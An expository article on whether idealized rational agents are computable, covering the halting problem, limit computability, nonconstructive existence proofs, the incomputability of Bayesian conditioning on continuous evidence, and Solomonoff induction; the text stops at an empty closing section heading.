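# Are idealized rational agents computable, or only proven to exist?

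## What separates a computable ideal from one that is only proven to exist?

Theories of rational agency describe ideal reasoners and decision makers, such as a forecaster whose probabilities match the observed frequencies, or an agent that never takes the worse of two options. Economists, statisticians, philosophers and computer scientists judge real agents against these ideals. Each ideal rests on a proof that something with the right properties exists. Some of these proofs contain an algorithm. Others give a procedure whose guesses eventually settle on the right answer, but with no signal that they have settled, and a few give no procedure at all. Computability theory, the branch of logic that studies what algorithms can do, makes these differences precise.

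Suppose an agent is given a computer program and an input, and earns a dollar if it correctly presses YES or NO to indicate whether the program ever stops on that input. One of the two buttons always pays, so an agent that always chooses best always earns the dollar. Such an agent decides the halting problem, which no algorithm can do, a result that goes back to Alan Turing's work of 1936.

Suppose a program H could always correctly determine whether a given program halts on a given input. We could then build a second program, D, that takes a program's text and runs H to check whether that program halts when given its own text. D then does the opposite: it loops forever if H outputs yes and stops if H outputs no. When D is given its own text, H's output about D is wrong, which contradicts the assumption. So any computable agent in the button-pressing job will, for some program, press the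 wrong button or never press one.

"Best" here means best given all the facts, including logical ones. An agent unsure whether a program halts could still bet sensibly, but ordinary probability theory gives every logical truth probability one, so the textbook ideal agent already knows whether the program halts. The impossibility applies to one agent facing all programs. For any single program, some computable agent earns the dollar, either the one that always presses YES or the one that always presses NO.

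### Computable, lower semicomputable, limit computable

A function on whole numbers or finite strings, such as doubling a number, is computable if an algorithm produces its value and halts on every input. Real numbers need more care because most have no finite description. Around 1912, before algorithms were formally defined, Émile Borel proposed that a number is computable if one can obtain a fraction as close to it as desired (Avigad and Brattka, 2012, *Computability and analysis*). The number π is computable in this sense because the series 4(1 − 1/3 + 1/5 − …) converges to it and the error at any point is smaller than the next term, so an algorithm can stop once that term is small enough.

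The definition uses approximations rather than digits because of a problem Turing noticed in a 1937 correction. If a procedure outputs 1/2, 1/2, 1/2 and so on, we can't yet determine the first binary digit, because a later output may be slightly above or below 1/2.

A quantity is lower semicomputable if an algorithm can produce rising estimates that converge to it, without necessarily giving a bound on their error. For example, if all programs are numbered 1, 2, 3, …, the sum of 2⁻ⁱ over every i for which program i halts is a definite number between 0 and 1. An algorithm can approach this number from below by running all the programs side by side, a few steps at a time, and adding 2⁻ⁱ whenever program i stops. Turing had remarked without proof that a rising, bounded, computable sequence may lack a computable limit. Ernst Specker constructed such a sequence in 1949, and according to *Computability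 and Analysis, a Historical Approach* (Brattka, 2016), he built it from the halting problem in this way.

To see that the total is not computable, suppose an algorithm could deliver it to any accuracy. Run the programs until the running total is less than 2⁻ⁿ short of it. From then on none of the first n programs can newly halt, because any of them would add at least 2⁻ⁿ. The algorithm would therefore settle the halting problem. (The central quantity in Solomonoff induction, a theory of ideal prediction, is also lower semicomputable.)

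Limit computability is the wider notion, because successive guesses may move in either direction as long as they converge. The halting problem is limit computable. A procedure can guess "runs forever" and switch to "halts" if the program stops, so the guess changes at most once. The difference between two lower semicomputable numbers is also limit computable, though its estimates can move up and down indefinitely. In *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, Leike (2016) compares a limit-computing program to an anytime algorithm. One can stop it at any time and read off a preliminary answer, which will be close to the correct one if the program has run long enough, but nobody knows how long that is.

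If a quantity is limit computable but not computable, no computable rule can give error bounds for its estimates that shrink to zero. Such a rule would supply the missing signal, because an algorithm could run until the bound fell below the requested accuracy, stop, and print its current guess. The quantity would then be computable. Turing observed in 1936 that a sequence with a computable rate of convergence has a computable limit. Computable bounds that stay large can still exist, but they are of little use. For example, the sum over halting programs lies between 0 and 1, so its estimates are always off by at most 1.

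### The first levels of the arithmetical hierarchy

Logicians classify incomputable sets by the quantifiers needed to define them. *On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) calls a set of whole numbers Σ₁ if membership can be stated as "there is a number such that", followed by a condition that an algorithm can check. "Program i halts" has this form because it means there is a step at which program i has stopped. The complement of a Σ₁ set is Π₁, as in "at every step, program i is still running". Σ₂ and Π₂ statements have two alternating quantifiers, with Σ₂ starting with "there is" and Π₂ with "for every". "Program i halts on every input" is Π₂, because for every input there must be a step at which the program stops.

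A set that is both Σₙ and Πₙ is Δₙ. The Δ₁ sets are computable, and the Δ₂ sets are limit computable. Emil Post proved that a set is Σₙ exactly when a machine can list its members with the help of an oracle for the level below. For Σ₂ this is a halting oracle, an imagined device that determines whether any given program stops. A real-valued function f is classified by the set of true comparisons of the form "f(x) is greater than the fraction q". If this set is Σ₁, f is lower semicomputable, and if it is Δ₂, f is limit computable.

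Δ₂ is the highest level at which an ordinary machine's guesses can eventually settle on the right answer. The question of whether a program halts on every input lies beyond Δ₂, so no computable sequence of guesses settles on the right answer for every program. Leike requires any ideal of a perfect agent to lie within this boundary, but that requirement needs a separate argument.

### Why computable functions are continuous

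Expected utilities and probabilities are real numbers, so functions of real numbers matter a good deal for agents. An algorithm for such a function f receives better and better approximations to x and must return better and better approximations to f(x). Borel saw that every function computable in this way is continuous.

A computable function on the real numbers must be continuous, because an algorithm can read only finitely many approximations to its input before it answers. Suppose it returns f(x) to within ε after reading x to some finite accuracy. Any x′ close enough to x could produce the same readings and so the same answer, which means f(x) and f(x′) cannot differ by more than 2ε. This rules out a function that jumps, such as one that is 0 for negative numbers and 1 for zero and above. Given the approximations 0, 0, 0, …, an algorithm for this function must eventually answer 1, but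 the number being approximated could still be slightly negative, in which case the correct answer is 0.

A function computed from a program that generates x, rather than from approximations to x, must still be continuous on the computable numbers. Avigad and Brattka credit this theorem to Kreisel, Lacombe and Shoenfield, and to Ceitin, who independently proved a slightly different version. Continuity alone does not make a function computable. As Borel pointed out, computing a value to a given precision also requires knowing how fast the function can vary.

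Equality of two real numbers is undecidable for a closely related reason. Given a program p, let r be 2⁻ᵗ if p halts at step t, and 0 if p never halts. This r is computable: to find it to within 2⁻ⁿ, run p for n steps. Yet r equals 0 exactly when p runs forever, so a test for equality would decide whether p halts. If two numbers do differ, however, computing both to increasing accuracy will eventually show which is larger. H. Gordon Rice proved these facts in the 1950s, and Borel had already noticed them informally. An agent faces this undecidability when it must choose between two actions whose expected values may be equal.

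### Existence proofs without a method

Many ideals in the theory of rationality come from theorems whose proofs contain no algorithm. Three mathematical tools account for most of them.

Compactness arguments can prove that something exists without providing a way to compute it. In a compact space, if every finite subset of a collection of closed conditions is met by some point, then some point meets them all. The simplest example is weak König's lemma, which says that every infinite binary tree has an infinite path. It is a special case of a result that Dénes König published in 1927. The proof builds the path from the root. At least one branch there leads to infinitely many nodes, so the path follows such a branch to the next node, where the same reasoning applies. No algorithm can carry out this procedure in general, because it would have to determine at each fork which branch is infinite.

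Some objects that compactness arguments prove to exist are even harder to compute. The Bolzano–Weierstrass theorem guarantees that every bounded sequence of real numbers has a subsequence that converges to a point, called a cluster point. Le Roux and Ziegler showed in 2008 that for some computable sequences no cluster point is even limit computable, as Brattka reports.

Game theory relies heavily on fixed point theorems. Brouwer proved that every continuous map f from a cube [0,1]ᵏ to itself has a point x with f(x) = x. Shizuo Kakutani extended this in 1941 to maps that assign a set to each point. Let K be a non-empty, compact, convex set in finite-dimensional space, and let F assign to each point x of K a non-empty convex subset F(x) of K. If the graph of F is closed, then some x belongs to F(x). John Nash used Kakutani's theorem to prove that every finite game has an equilibrium. One standard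 proof of Brouwer's theorem uses an algorithm to find points that f barely moves on finer and finer grids, then applies Bolzano–Weierstrass to extract a limit, a step that is not algorithmic.

No proof of Brouwer's fixed-point theorem can provide a way to compute a fixed point for every computable map, because some computable maps have no computable fixed point. Orevkov gave an example in 1963, and Baigger gave another in 1985. Baigger's is a map of the unit square that is computable in the modern sense. *Computable counter-examples to the Brouwer fixed-point theorem* (2008) surveys both constructions.

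The axiom of choice goes furthest in asserting that something exists without showing how to find it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Axiom of Choice* gives the modern form, which states that for any collection of non-empty sets there is a function that picks one element from each. Often a rule for picking the elements makes the axiom unnecessary. For non-empty sets of whole numbers, the rule can be to take the smallest member. *A Gentle Introduction to the Axiom of Choice* (2025) makes the same point about the Bolzano–Weierstrass theorem, where the usual proof chooses infinitely many terms from a sequence, and each choice can be the earliest term that qualifies. No such rule is available for the collection of all non-empty sets of real numbers. The standard axioms of set theory prove that a choice function exists for this collection, but they do not prove of any formula that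 it defines one.

It is unclear how much of the nonconstructivity comes from the axiom of choice itself. Kurt Gödel described a universe of sets, L, in which every set arises by explicit definition, and the axiom of choice is true in L because the definitions supply the choices. A University of Birmingham text on set theory therefore suggests that the really nonconstructive assumption may be the power set axiom, which admits all subsets of a set without specifying how they arise.

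### A nonconstructive proof can have a computable object

A proof that gives no method leaves open whether a method exists. The proof of Nash's theorem relies on a fixed point theorem, but in a two-player game whose payoffs are fractions, a finite search can find an equilibrium. The search goes through every pair of sets of options that the players might mix and checks whether a system of linear inequalities has a solution for each pair. In *Weihrauch Complexity in Computable Analysis*, Brattka, Gherardi and Pauly (2017) accordingly rate the computational content of Nash's theorem as significantly weaker than that of Brouwer's fixed point theorem.

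Although Brouwer's theorem is nonconstructive, an algorithm can find, for any ε > 0, a point that f moves by less than ε. It tests points with rational coordinates one after another, with increasing accuracy, until it finds one. The search must end because the theorem guarantees that a fixed point exists, and f moves rational points close enough to it by less than ε. However, the point the algorithm finds may be far from any fixed point.

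In one dimension, Brouwer's theorem reduces to the intermediate value theorem, by which a continuous function that is negative at one end of an interval and positive at the other has a zero in between. If the function is computable, it always has a computable zero. If some fraction is a zero, that zero is computable. If no fraction is, repeatedly halving the interval computes a zero, because the sign at each midpoint can be determined in finitely many steps. But no algorithm can tell which case holds, and no algorithm can compute a zero for every such function. For example, a function may have a flat stretch in the middle whose height is 0 to every accuracy checked so far. If the height is slightly positive, the zero lies to the left of the stretch, and if it is slightly negative, to the right. An algorithm must name an approximate zero after checking the height to only finite accuracy, so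 a tiny change in the height can make its answer wrong.

An explicit definition also does not guarantee that an object is computable. The sum over halting programs is not computable, even though it can be defined completely in one line without the axiom of choice or compactness.

### The leftmost branch

A general result about effectively closed sets of infinite binary sequences limits how incomputable the objects produced by compactness arguments can be. An algorithm defines such a set by listing forbidden finite strings, and the set contains every sequence that begins with none of them. If a sequence is not in the set, one of its opening segments will appear on the list after a finite time, but no finite wait can confirm that a sequence is in the set.

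An effectively closed set can be non-empty and have no computable member. One example is the set of all binary sequences whose n-th bit differs from the output of program n on input n whenever that program halts with output 0 or 1. The set is effectively closed because if a sequence breaks this rule, running the programs will eventually reveal it. It is non-empty because the rule excludes at most one of the two possible values for each bit. No member is computable, because if program e computed one, its output on input e would be the member's e-th bit, which the rule requires to differ from that output.

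Stephen Kleene found the first example in 1952, in a setting closer to ideal reasoners. *The Prehistory of the Subsystems of Second-Order Arithmetic* (Dean and Walsh, 2016) reconstructs it as the set of all ways to mark every sentence of arithmetic true or false so that no contradiction follows from these markings and the usual axioms. If a reasoner accepted those axioms and had a consistent opinion on every arithmetical sentence, its opinions would be a member of this set, and no member is computable.

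A halting oracle is enough to compute a member of the set, one bit at a time. The procedure first asks whether every sequence that begins with 0 eventually runs into the forbidden list. By compactness, if they all do, then they all do by some finite length. A search for such a length therefore halts exactly when no member begins with 0, and the oracle can determine whether it halts. If it halts, the first bit is 1, and otherwise it is 0. The procedure chooses each later bit the same way, considering only sequences that extend the bits already chosen. It can always continue because the set is non-empty and each choice leaves at least one member that extends the bits chosen so far. The resulting sequence is the leftmost branch of the tree.

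An ordinary machine can approach the same branch without an oracle. At stage s, it guesses the leftmost string of length s that the algorithm has not yet ruled out. As the algorithm rules out more strings, the guess can move only to the right, so the first n bits change at most 2ⁿ − 1 times before they settle. The leftmost branch is therefore limit-computable and, read as a binary fraction, even lower semicomputable. Thus every non-empty effectively closed set of binary sequences has a limit-computable member, a result that *A Survey of Muchnik and Medvedev degrees* (2010) lists as the Kreisel basis theorem, after the logician Georg Kreisel. In 1972, Carl Jockusch and Robert Soare proved the stronger result that some member is low, meaning that the halting problem for machines that can consult it is no harder than the ordinary halting problem.

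If the set has exactly one member, that member is computable, because at every fork one side must eventually end and the algorithm can wait to see which. More generally, an effectively closed set with no computable member must be uncountable (*Minimal bounds and members of effectively closed sets*, 2018). Solutions can therefore all be uncomputable only when there are uncountably many of them and nothing to select among them.

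The argument also applies to fixed points. If f moves a point, computing f at that point precisely enough will reveal this, so the fixed points of a computable map of the cube form an effectively closed set, as *Connected Choice and the Brouwer Fixed Point Theorem* (2012) observes. Baigger's map therefore has a limit-computable fixed point. When listing the forbidden strings requires a halting oracle, as it does for the cluster points in the Bolzano–Weierstrass theorem, the same walk needs a stronger oracle and the guarantee rises one level, to Δ₃.

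### The scale

An ideal's place on the scale below depends on the object itself, not on how it was first proven to exist. Establishing the exact place takes two arguments. A procedure or definition shows that the object is at least as computable as claimed, and a reduction, usually from the halting problem, shows that it is no more computable than that. A claim about a single object also differs from a claim about a method that works for all inputs. For example, every computable function that changes sign on an interval has a computable zero there, but no single algorithm finds a zero for every such function. The lower semicomputable quantities belong to the second row and are its best-behaved members. The last row is not another level of the arithmetical hierarchy, because the hierarchy contains only what an arithmetical formula can define.

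| Place on the scale | What there is | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Computable | An algorithm that halts with the answer, to any accuracy asked for | π |
| Limit computable (Δ₂) | Guesses that converge, with no signal that they are close | The sum over halting programs; a fixed point of Baigger's map |
| Higher in the hierarchy | A definition with more alternating quantifiers, out of reach of any converging sequence of computable guesses | The set of programs that halt on every input |
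| Known only by the axiom of choice | A proof of existence, and no formula provably singling out an instance | A choice function for all non-empty sets of real numbers |

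## Can an ideal reasoner compute how its evidence should change its beliefs?

A Bayesian reasoner starts with a joint distribution, which gives a probability to every combination of hypothesis and observation. It learns by conditioning, which means that when it observes D, its new probability for A is the old probability that A and D both hold, divided by the old probability of D. Suppose one person in a hundred has a disease, and a test comes out positive for 90% of those who have it and 5% of those who don't. The probability of having the disease and testing positive is 0.009, and the probability of testing positive is 0.0585, so a positive result raises the probability of disease from 1% to 0.009/0.0585, or about 15%.

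When the evidence is discrete, as it is here, a reasoner that can compute its joint distribution can also compute this ratio. It refines its estimate of the denominator until the estimate is precise enough to show that the denominator is above zero, and then divides. *On the Computability of Conditional Probability* (Ackerman, Freer and Roy, 2010) also describes a method that doesn't calculate any probabilities. It draws pairs of hypothesis and observation from the joint distribution until an observation matches the evidence, then keeps the hypothesis from that pair. The kept hypotheses follow the conditional distribution exactly. Conditioning Solomonoff's prior on a finite string also means computing a ratio, but both methods need a computable joint distribution, and Solomonoff's prior is not computable.

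### Evidence with probability zero

The ratio is undefined when the evidence is the exact value of a continuous quantity. If a temperature is equally likely to be anywhere between 20 and 30 degrees, the probability that it equals any particular real number is zero. The probability that it equals that number and A is true is also zero, so the ratio is 0/0. Yet the temperature always has some exact value, and the reasoner should be able to learn from it.

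In 1933 Andrei Kolmogorov got around this by defining the conditional probabilities for all readings at once. A function f gives the conditional probability of A if, for every set B of possible readings,

P(A and D ∈ B) = ∫_B f(x) P_D(dx),

where P_D is the distribution of the readings. In other words, averaging f over the readings in B must give back the right total probability.

By the Radon–Nikodym theorem, such an f exists. If μ and ν are measures that meet a mild finiteness condition, and μ(B) is zero whenever ν(B) is zero, then there is a function whose integral over any set B with respect to ν equals μ(B). This function is called the density of μ with respect to ν. Here ν(B) is the probability that the reading falls in B, and μ(B) is the probability that it falls in B and A also holds.

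The theorem doesn't show how to compute f(x), or even determine its value at a given reading. Each single reading has probability zero, so changing f only at 25 degrees leaves every integral the same. The definition alone therefore leaves the reasoner's belief after any particular reading open. Requiring f to be continuous removes this ambiguity at x if every neighbourhood of x has positive probability. Two continuous versions that differed at x would also differ throughout some neighbourhood of x, so they could not both satisfy Kolmogorov's equation.

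*Computability of the Radon-Nikodym derivative* (Hoyrup, Rojas and Weihrauch, 2011) shows that finding the density the general theorem guarantees is exactly as hard as turning a list of a set's members, in no particular order, into a yes-or-no answer for every number. For the set of halting programs, this second task is the halting problem. But the densities in the paper's proof need not be conditional probabilities, so conditioning might still have been an easier special case.

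A more concrete approach is to condition on D lying in smaller and smaller intervals around x, each with positive probability, and take the limit. Bauwens, Shen and Takahashi (2016), in *Conditional probabilities and van Lambalgen theorem revisited*, treat the evidence as an infinite sequence of bits and condition on longer and longer opening segments. The limit exists with probability one, but it can fail to exist at particular points. They give an example of a distribution on a square for which the conditional probabilities of the two halves keep oscillating between 1/3 and 2/3 as the interval shrinks.

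Even where the limit exists, it may be incomputable. In another of their examples, a₁, a₂, … is a computable rising sequence of fractions whose limit α is not computable. A random point (x, y) lies in the unit square, with x as the evidence and y as the unknown. Above height α, the distribution is uniform. Below α, the mass of each horizontal band between one aₙ and the next is moved sideways onto a few vertical lines at binary fractions, and these lines get closer together from band to band. If x is not a binary fraction, the vertical line at x therefore has no mass below α, and the conditional distribution of y is uniform on [α, 1]. Its density there, 1/(1 − α), is not computable.

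The joint distribution remains computable because the mass moves only sideways, over shorter and shorter distances. To find the probability of a rectangle of width 2⁻ⁿ, an algorithm needs only a₁ to aₙ, since all later moves stay inside columns of that width.

### Beliefs that jump at every reading

Ackerman and colleagues begin with a distribution that no algorithm can condition on, because the result of conditioning is discontinuous. To sample from it, a program tosses a fair coin. If the coin lands heads, the program picks a rational number between 0 and 1 from a fixed list r₀, r₁, r₂, …, choosing rₙ with probability 2⁻ⁿ⁻¹. If it lands tails, the program picks a real number uniformly from the same interval. The program can print the chosen number to any accuracy.

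Now suppose the reasoner sees the number and wants the probability of heads. A uniform draw is irrational with probability one, so the answer is 1 for every rational and 0 for almost every irrational. Every interval, however short, contains both kinds, so an algorithm can't determine the answer from any finite number of digits. Ignoring a set of numbers with probability zero doesn't help, because each rational has positive probability and the remaining irrationals still appear in every interval.

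The reasoner can still do well on average by answering "heads" whenever the reading falls in a tiny window around one of the first k rationals on the list, and "tails" otherwise. With suitable windows, the average error is below 2⁻ᵏ, but the reasoner still has no reliable answer for the particular reading it has.

Conditioning, the operation that takes a joint distribution and a reading to a new belief, is discontinuous even if we consider only joint distributions whose conditional distributions are continuous. For any joint distribution, any reading x and any belief we choose, we can add a tiny amount of probability at x, distributed according to that belief, and ensure that no other probability lies exactly at x. This barely changes the joint distribution, but the reasoner's belief after reading x is now the one we chose. Therefore, no finite approximation of the joint distribution constrains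 the belief at x.

This limits probabilistic programming languages, which let a user describe a model as a program that generates random samples and are designed to compute the model's conditional distributions automatically. Given any program meant to output correct facts about such distributions, Ackerman and colleagues show how to rewrite the model's description, without changing the model itself, so that the program outputs no informative fact about the belief at x.

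### How halting times enter a conditional distribution

These results leave open whether one fixed, continuous example can be incomputable. The main theorem of Ackerman and colleagues constructs one.

Suppose we number all programs 0, 1, 2, … and draw a program N at random, choosing program n with probability (4/5)·5⁻ⁿ. We then generate a number X between 0 and 1, one binary digit at a time. The digits are fair coin flips, except that if program N halts at step k, the k-th digit is 0 with probability 2/3.

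The pair (N, X) is computable. To produce the k-th digit, the sampler runs program N for k steps and checks whether it halted before step k, halts at step k, or is still running. It then flips the coin for that case, so it can produce every digit without determining whether N will eventually halt.

The reasoner has the harder task of working out how probable each program is after seeing X exactly. If program n never halts, X has density 1 everywhere. If program n halts at step k, the density is 4/3 at numbers whose k-th digit is 0, and 2/3 at numbers whose k-th digit is 1. To compare the programs, the reasoner has to multiply each program's prior probability by its density at the observed X, which is 1 exactly when the program never halts.

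A single probability is enough to recover all of this. Let program 0 be an obvious infinite loop. By Bayes' rule, its probability after the reading x is 3/τ, where

τ = a₀ + a₁/5 + a₂/25 + …

and aₙ is three times the density that program n gives to x. So aₙ is 3 if program n never halts, and 2 or 4 if it does. If program 1 halts at a step where x has the digit 0, and program 2 at a step where x has the digit 1, then τ begins 3 + 4/5 + 2/25.

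We can read off these terms one at a time. Everything after the first term adds between 1/2 and 1, so τ lies between 2.5 and 3 if a₀ is 2, between 3.5 and 4 if a₀ is 3, and between 4.5 and 5 if a₀ is 4. An estimate of τ to within 0.2 is enough to tell these cases apart. Subtracting a₀ from τ and multiplying by 5 gives a number of the same form that begins with a₁, and the same steps then find a₁ and each later term. An algorithm that computes the new probability of program 0 would therefore decide which programs halt, even for evidence as simple as x = 1/3, whose binary digits alternate 0, 1, 0, 1.

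Ackerman and colleagues also show that allowing an algorithm to fail on a few readings doesn't help, since none succeeds on any set of readings with total probability above 5/6. But a machine with a halting oracle can compute the conditional distribution with probability one.

The conditional distribution in this example is continuous except at binary fractions, where the densities jump. To check whether these jumps made the distribution uncomputable, Ackerman and colleagues smoothed them out by replacing the single biased digit with a random quantity whose density has derivatives of every order. The conditional distribution then has a version that is continuous everywhere, but there is still no algorithm that computes it on any set of readings with probability above 11/12.

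Ackerman, Freer and Roy (2015) give a simpler smooth construction in *On Computability and Disintegration*, and credit the idea to an anonymous referee. Each program m gets two outcomes, with a combined probability of 2⁻ᵐ⁻¹ at every reading x. If the program halts at step k, the first outcome's share varies in proportion to 1 + cos(2ᵏ⁺¹πx), and the second outcome gets the rest. If the program never halts, the two outcomes split the probability equally. At x = 0 the cosine is at its peak, so the first outcome for program 0 has probability 1/2 if program 0 halts and 1/4 if it doesn't.

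The joint distribution doesn't reveal this difference in any finite time. If the program halts at step j or later, an interval whose endpoints are multiples of 2⁻ʲ holds a whole number of waves, over which the average is 1. An algorithm can therefore compute the interval's probability by running the program for j steps. If the program is still running, the interval has the same probability whether or not the program ever halts.

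### When updating is computable

Bayesian statisticians condition on continuous measurements every day, usually without trouble. Ackerman and colleagues explain this by listing conditions under which an algorithm exists:

| Kind of evidence | What the algorithm needs |
|---|---|
| Discrete | Each possible value has positive probability, and an algorithm can tell the values apart |
| Continuous, with a conditional density | The density of the evidence under each hypothesis is positive, bounded and computable |
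| A quantity plus noise | The noise is independent of everything else in the model and has a bounded, computable density |
| An exchangeable sequence | An algorithm can sample the sequence |

If the reading has a computable conditional density given each hypothesis, the reasoner can use Bayes' rule to compute its updated beliefs. To find the probability of A, it integrates the density of the observed reading over the hypotheses in A, weighted by prior probability, and divides by the same integral over all hypotheses. Both integrals are computable. The incomputable examples also have conditional densities, but no algorithm can compute those densities.

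A sequence of observations is exchangeable if its probability doesn't depend on their order. Bruno de Finetti proved that such a sequence behaves like independent draws from one unknown distribution. Cameron Freer and Daniel Roy showed how to turn an algorithm that samples the sequence into one that computes the reasoner's beliefs about that distribution. Their method covers many models that have no conditional density.

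Noise helps because it gives the reading a density. If the reasoner sees X = U + E, where U is the true quantity and E is the noise, then the density of the reading x given U = u is the density of the noise at x − u. This is computable whatever the distribution of U.

Suppose the coin picks a rational number for heads and a real number for tails, and the rationals are listed in order of their denominators, starting with 1/2. An exact reading of 1/2 makes heads certain, but irrational readings arbitrarily close to 1/2 make tails certain. Adding bell-shaped noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 removes this jump. At a reading of 0.50, the density is about 20 for heads (half of the noise's peak height, 39.9) and 1 for tails, so the probability of heads is about 95%. At 0.51 it is about 92%. Nearby readings now give similar probabilities, and a few digits of the reading are enough for a good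 estimate.

Noise also makes programs that halt late hard to distinguish from programs that run forever. In the cosine construction at x = 1/2, a program that halts has density 2 and one that runs forever has density 1. With noise of 0.01, the density for a program that halts at step 5 falls from 2 to about 1.13. The density is 1.0003 for a program that halts at step 6, and within 10⁻¹³ of 1 for one that halts at step 7. A reasoner that wants its answer to ten decimal places can run each program for seven steps and treat any still running as if they never halt.

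As the noise shrinks to zero, the noisy answers approach the exact one. But no algorithm can take a desired accuracy and return a noise level small enough to achieve it, because that would make the exact answer computable. Detecting a program that halts at step k requires noise no larger than roughly 2⁻ᵏ, and there is no computable bound on how late a program may halt.

### As hard as taking a limit

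The halting problem makes conditioning incomputable, and the 2015 paper shows exactly how incomputable it is for joint distributions with a unique continuous conditional distribution. The result concerns disintegration, the map from every possible reading to the corresponding conditional distribution. Disintegration is Weihrauch equivalent to Lim, an operation that takes a convergent sequence and returns its limit without being told how fast the sequence converges. This means that an ordinary algorithm can carry out either operation by using the other once.

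The cosine construction proves one direction. It turns any list of a set's members into a joint distribution whose disintegration can be used to decide what belongs to the set. Deciding membership from such a list is exactly as hard as Lim.

For the other direction, the algorithm lists small neighbourhoods of readings. Each has positive probability, so conditioning on it means taking a ratio of probabilities. For a given accuracy, the algorithm looks for neighbourhoods that contain smaller ones with noticeably different conditional distributions. It finds any such difference in finite time, but it can't confirm in finite time that a neighbourhood has none, so it uses Lim once to identify the neighbourhoods without one. The algorithm then picks one of these that contains the actual reading, and its conditional distribution is close to the exact one. Continuity ensures that there is such a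 neighbourhood for every accuracy.

Conditioning in this class is therefore limit computable. An ordinary machine can condition on the first ten digits of a reading, then on the first hundred, and so on. Its answers converge to the exact conditional distribution, but in general no algorithm can compute how far the current answer is from the exact one.

Real instruments report only finitely many digits, so real evidence is always discrete and its conditional probabilities are computable. A reasoner that conditions on a rounded reading, and treats it as rounded, makes no mistake. But incomputability matters when the reasoner uses the rounded answer in place of the exact one, because it may be unable to tell whether further digits would change its beliefs.

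The upper bound does not require continuity. Ackerman and colleagues also treat some discontinuous cases in which the answer depends on the kind of neighbourhood used. One use of Lim is still enough if an algorithm can list suitable neighbourhoods, and one particular distribution requires the full strength of Lim.

By a theorem of Paul Lévy, a reasoner's estimates of a quantity converge to the true value with probability one as evidence accumulates. In *Algorithmic Randomness, Effective Disintegrations, and Rates of Convergence to the Truth*, Huttegger, Walsh and Zaffora Blando (2024) look for a computable rate of convergence, which is an algorithm that computes how much evidence is enough for a given accuracy. They consider only problems where conditioning is well behaved. For quantities that an algorithm can approximate from below and whose average size is computable, such a rate exists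 along some random streams of evidence. If the average size need not be computable, there are settings in which every suitably random stream has some quantity with no computable rate. The proof again uses the halting problem.

A reasoner can compute every update correctly and still have beliefs that don't converge to the truth. In *Schnorr Randomness and Effective Bayesian Consistency and Inconsistency*, Huttegger, Walsh and Zaffora Blando (2025) consider a reasoner that sees a series of whole numbers drawn from an unknown distribution. The evidence at each stage is discrete, so conditioning is a ratio of two integrals. They construct computable priors under which the beliefs converge to the truth whenever the true distribution is random with respect to the prior, but not when it is a particular computable distribution.

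### Incomputable or merely slow

Most practical difficulties with Bayesian inference are unrelated to incomputability. With finitely many variables, each with finitely many values, an algorithm can always add up the relevant probabilities and divide. But the sum may be too long to compute in practice, since three hundred yes-or-no variables have about 2 × 10⁹⁰ combinations. Rejection sampling can also take too long, because evidence with a probability of one in a billion takes a billion draws on average to appear.

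Cleverer methods help in many cases, but probably not in all. A one-way function is easy to compute and hard to reverse, and much of cryptography assumes that such functions exist. Suppose a reasoner knows that a string of n bits was chosen at random and sees the function's output for that string. Conditioning on the output means finding the strings that could have produced it. As Ackerman and colleagues note, even drawing one sample from this conditional distribution is then infeasible for long strings, although a program that tries all 2ⁿ strings would eventually succeed. Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved in 1993 that even approximate inference is NP-hard for Bayesian networks, which describe a joint distribution through the dependencies between variables. An efficient general method would therefore solve a large class of problems for which nobody knows a fast algorithm.

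In these cases, more computing time eventually gives the reasoner an answer it can rely on. For the distributions that encode halting times, more time also improves the answer, but the reasoner has no general way to tell when the answer is good enough.

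## How far from computable is Solomonoff induction?

In 1964 Ray Solomonoff described a Bayesian reasoner that assigns probabilities to what comes next in a sequence, given only the opening symbols. No algorithm can compute its prior, which covers every pattern that a program can produce and favours patterns with short programs.

### A prior over random programs

The prior uses a monotone machine, a computer that reads its input and writes its output one bit at a time and can't erase what it has written. It may print a few bits and then run forever without printing another. A universal monotone machine U can imitate any other monotone machine T. For each T there is a string q such that U, given q followed by any input, prints what T would print on that input.

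Solomonoff's prior M gives a string x the probability that U prints something beginning with x when its input is a stream of fair coin flips. A particular program of k bits appears at the start of the stream with probability 2⁻ᵏ, so

M(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p)),

where ℓ(p) is the length of p in bits. The sum runs over the programs p that make U print x, leaving out any that merely extend a shorter program in the sum.

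*Principles of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI* (Sunehag and Hutter, 2011) derives this prior from four demands on a predictor. It must choose a program to make its guesses, and its choices must be consistent in the way a rational bettor's are. Its initial choice may depend only on the programs' lengths and the stakes. The predictor must keep its program as long as the program's output agrees with the evidence and the stakes stay the same.

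The most important property of M is dominance. Let μ be any computable probability measure on sequences. Some machine T produces sequences with distribution μ from coin flips, and U simulates T whenever the flips begin with a certain fixed string q. Therefore M(x) ≥ 2^(−ℓ(q)) μ(x) for every string x, where ℓ(q) is the length of q.

This limits how much worse M's predictions can be than μ's. Log loss, a common score for forecasters, is −log₂ of the probability the forecaster gave to the symbol that occurred. A probability of 1/8, for example, gives a loss of 3 bits. Over a string x, M's losses add up to −log₂ M(x), which by dominance exceeds μ's total by at most ℓ(q) bits. If q is 100 bits long, the excess over a million symbols averages at most 0.0001 bits per symbol.

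For example, suppose a 20-bit program prints zeros forever. Then M gives every string of zeros a probability of at least 2⁻²⁰. Each time M gives the next zero a probability of 1/2 or less, the probability of the string at least halves, so this can happen at most 20 times. The same argument works for any threshold below 1, so the probability of the next zero converges to 1. Every computable sequence has a program that prints it, so M eventually predicts all of them.

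If the source is random but computable, M's predictions converge to the true probabilities with probability one. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking*, also quote a bound on wrong guesses. If a forecaster that knows the source makes E errors, M makes on average E errors plus a number of order √E.

### Estimates from below but not from above

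M is lower semicomputable for the same reason the sum over halting programs is. An algorithm runs all programs in parallel and adds 2⁻ᵏ whenever a program of k bits has finished printing x. If the programs 00, 0110 and 1011 have printed x so far, M(x) is at least 1/4 + 1/16 + 1/16 = 3/8.

To get an upper estimate, the algorithm could add up the probabilities of the inputs on which U has printed something that conflicts with x, and subtract the total from 1. But on some inputs U prints only part of x and then nothing more. Neither sum ever includes these inputs, so the two estimates don't meet. If U kept printing on almost every input, the gap would close and M would be computable.

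These inputs also make M a semimeasure rather than a probability measure. The strings x0 and x1 together have less probability than x, because U sometimes prints x and then stops printing.

### The sequence that does what M makes unlikely

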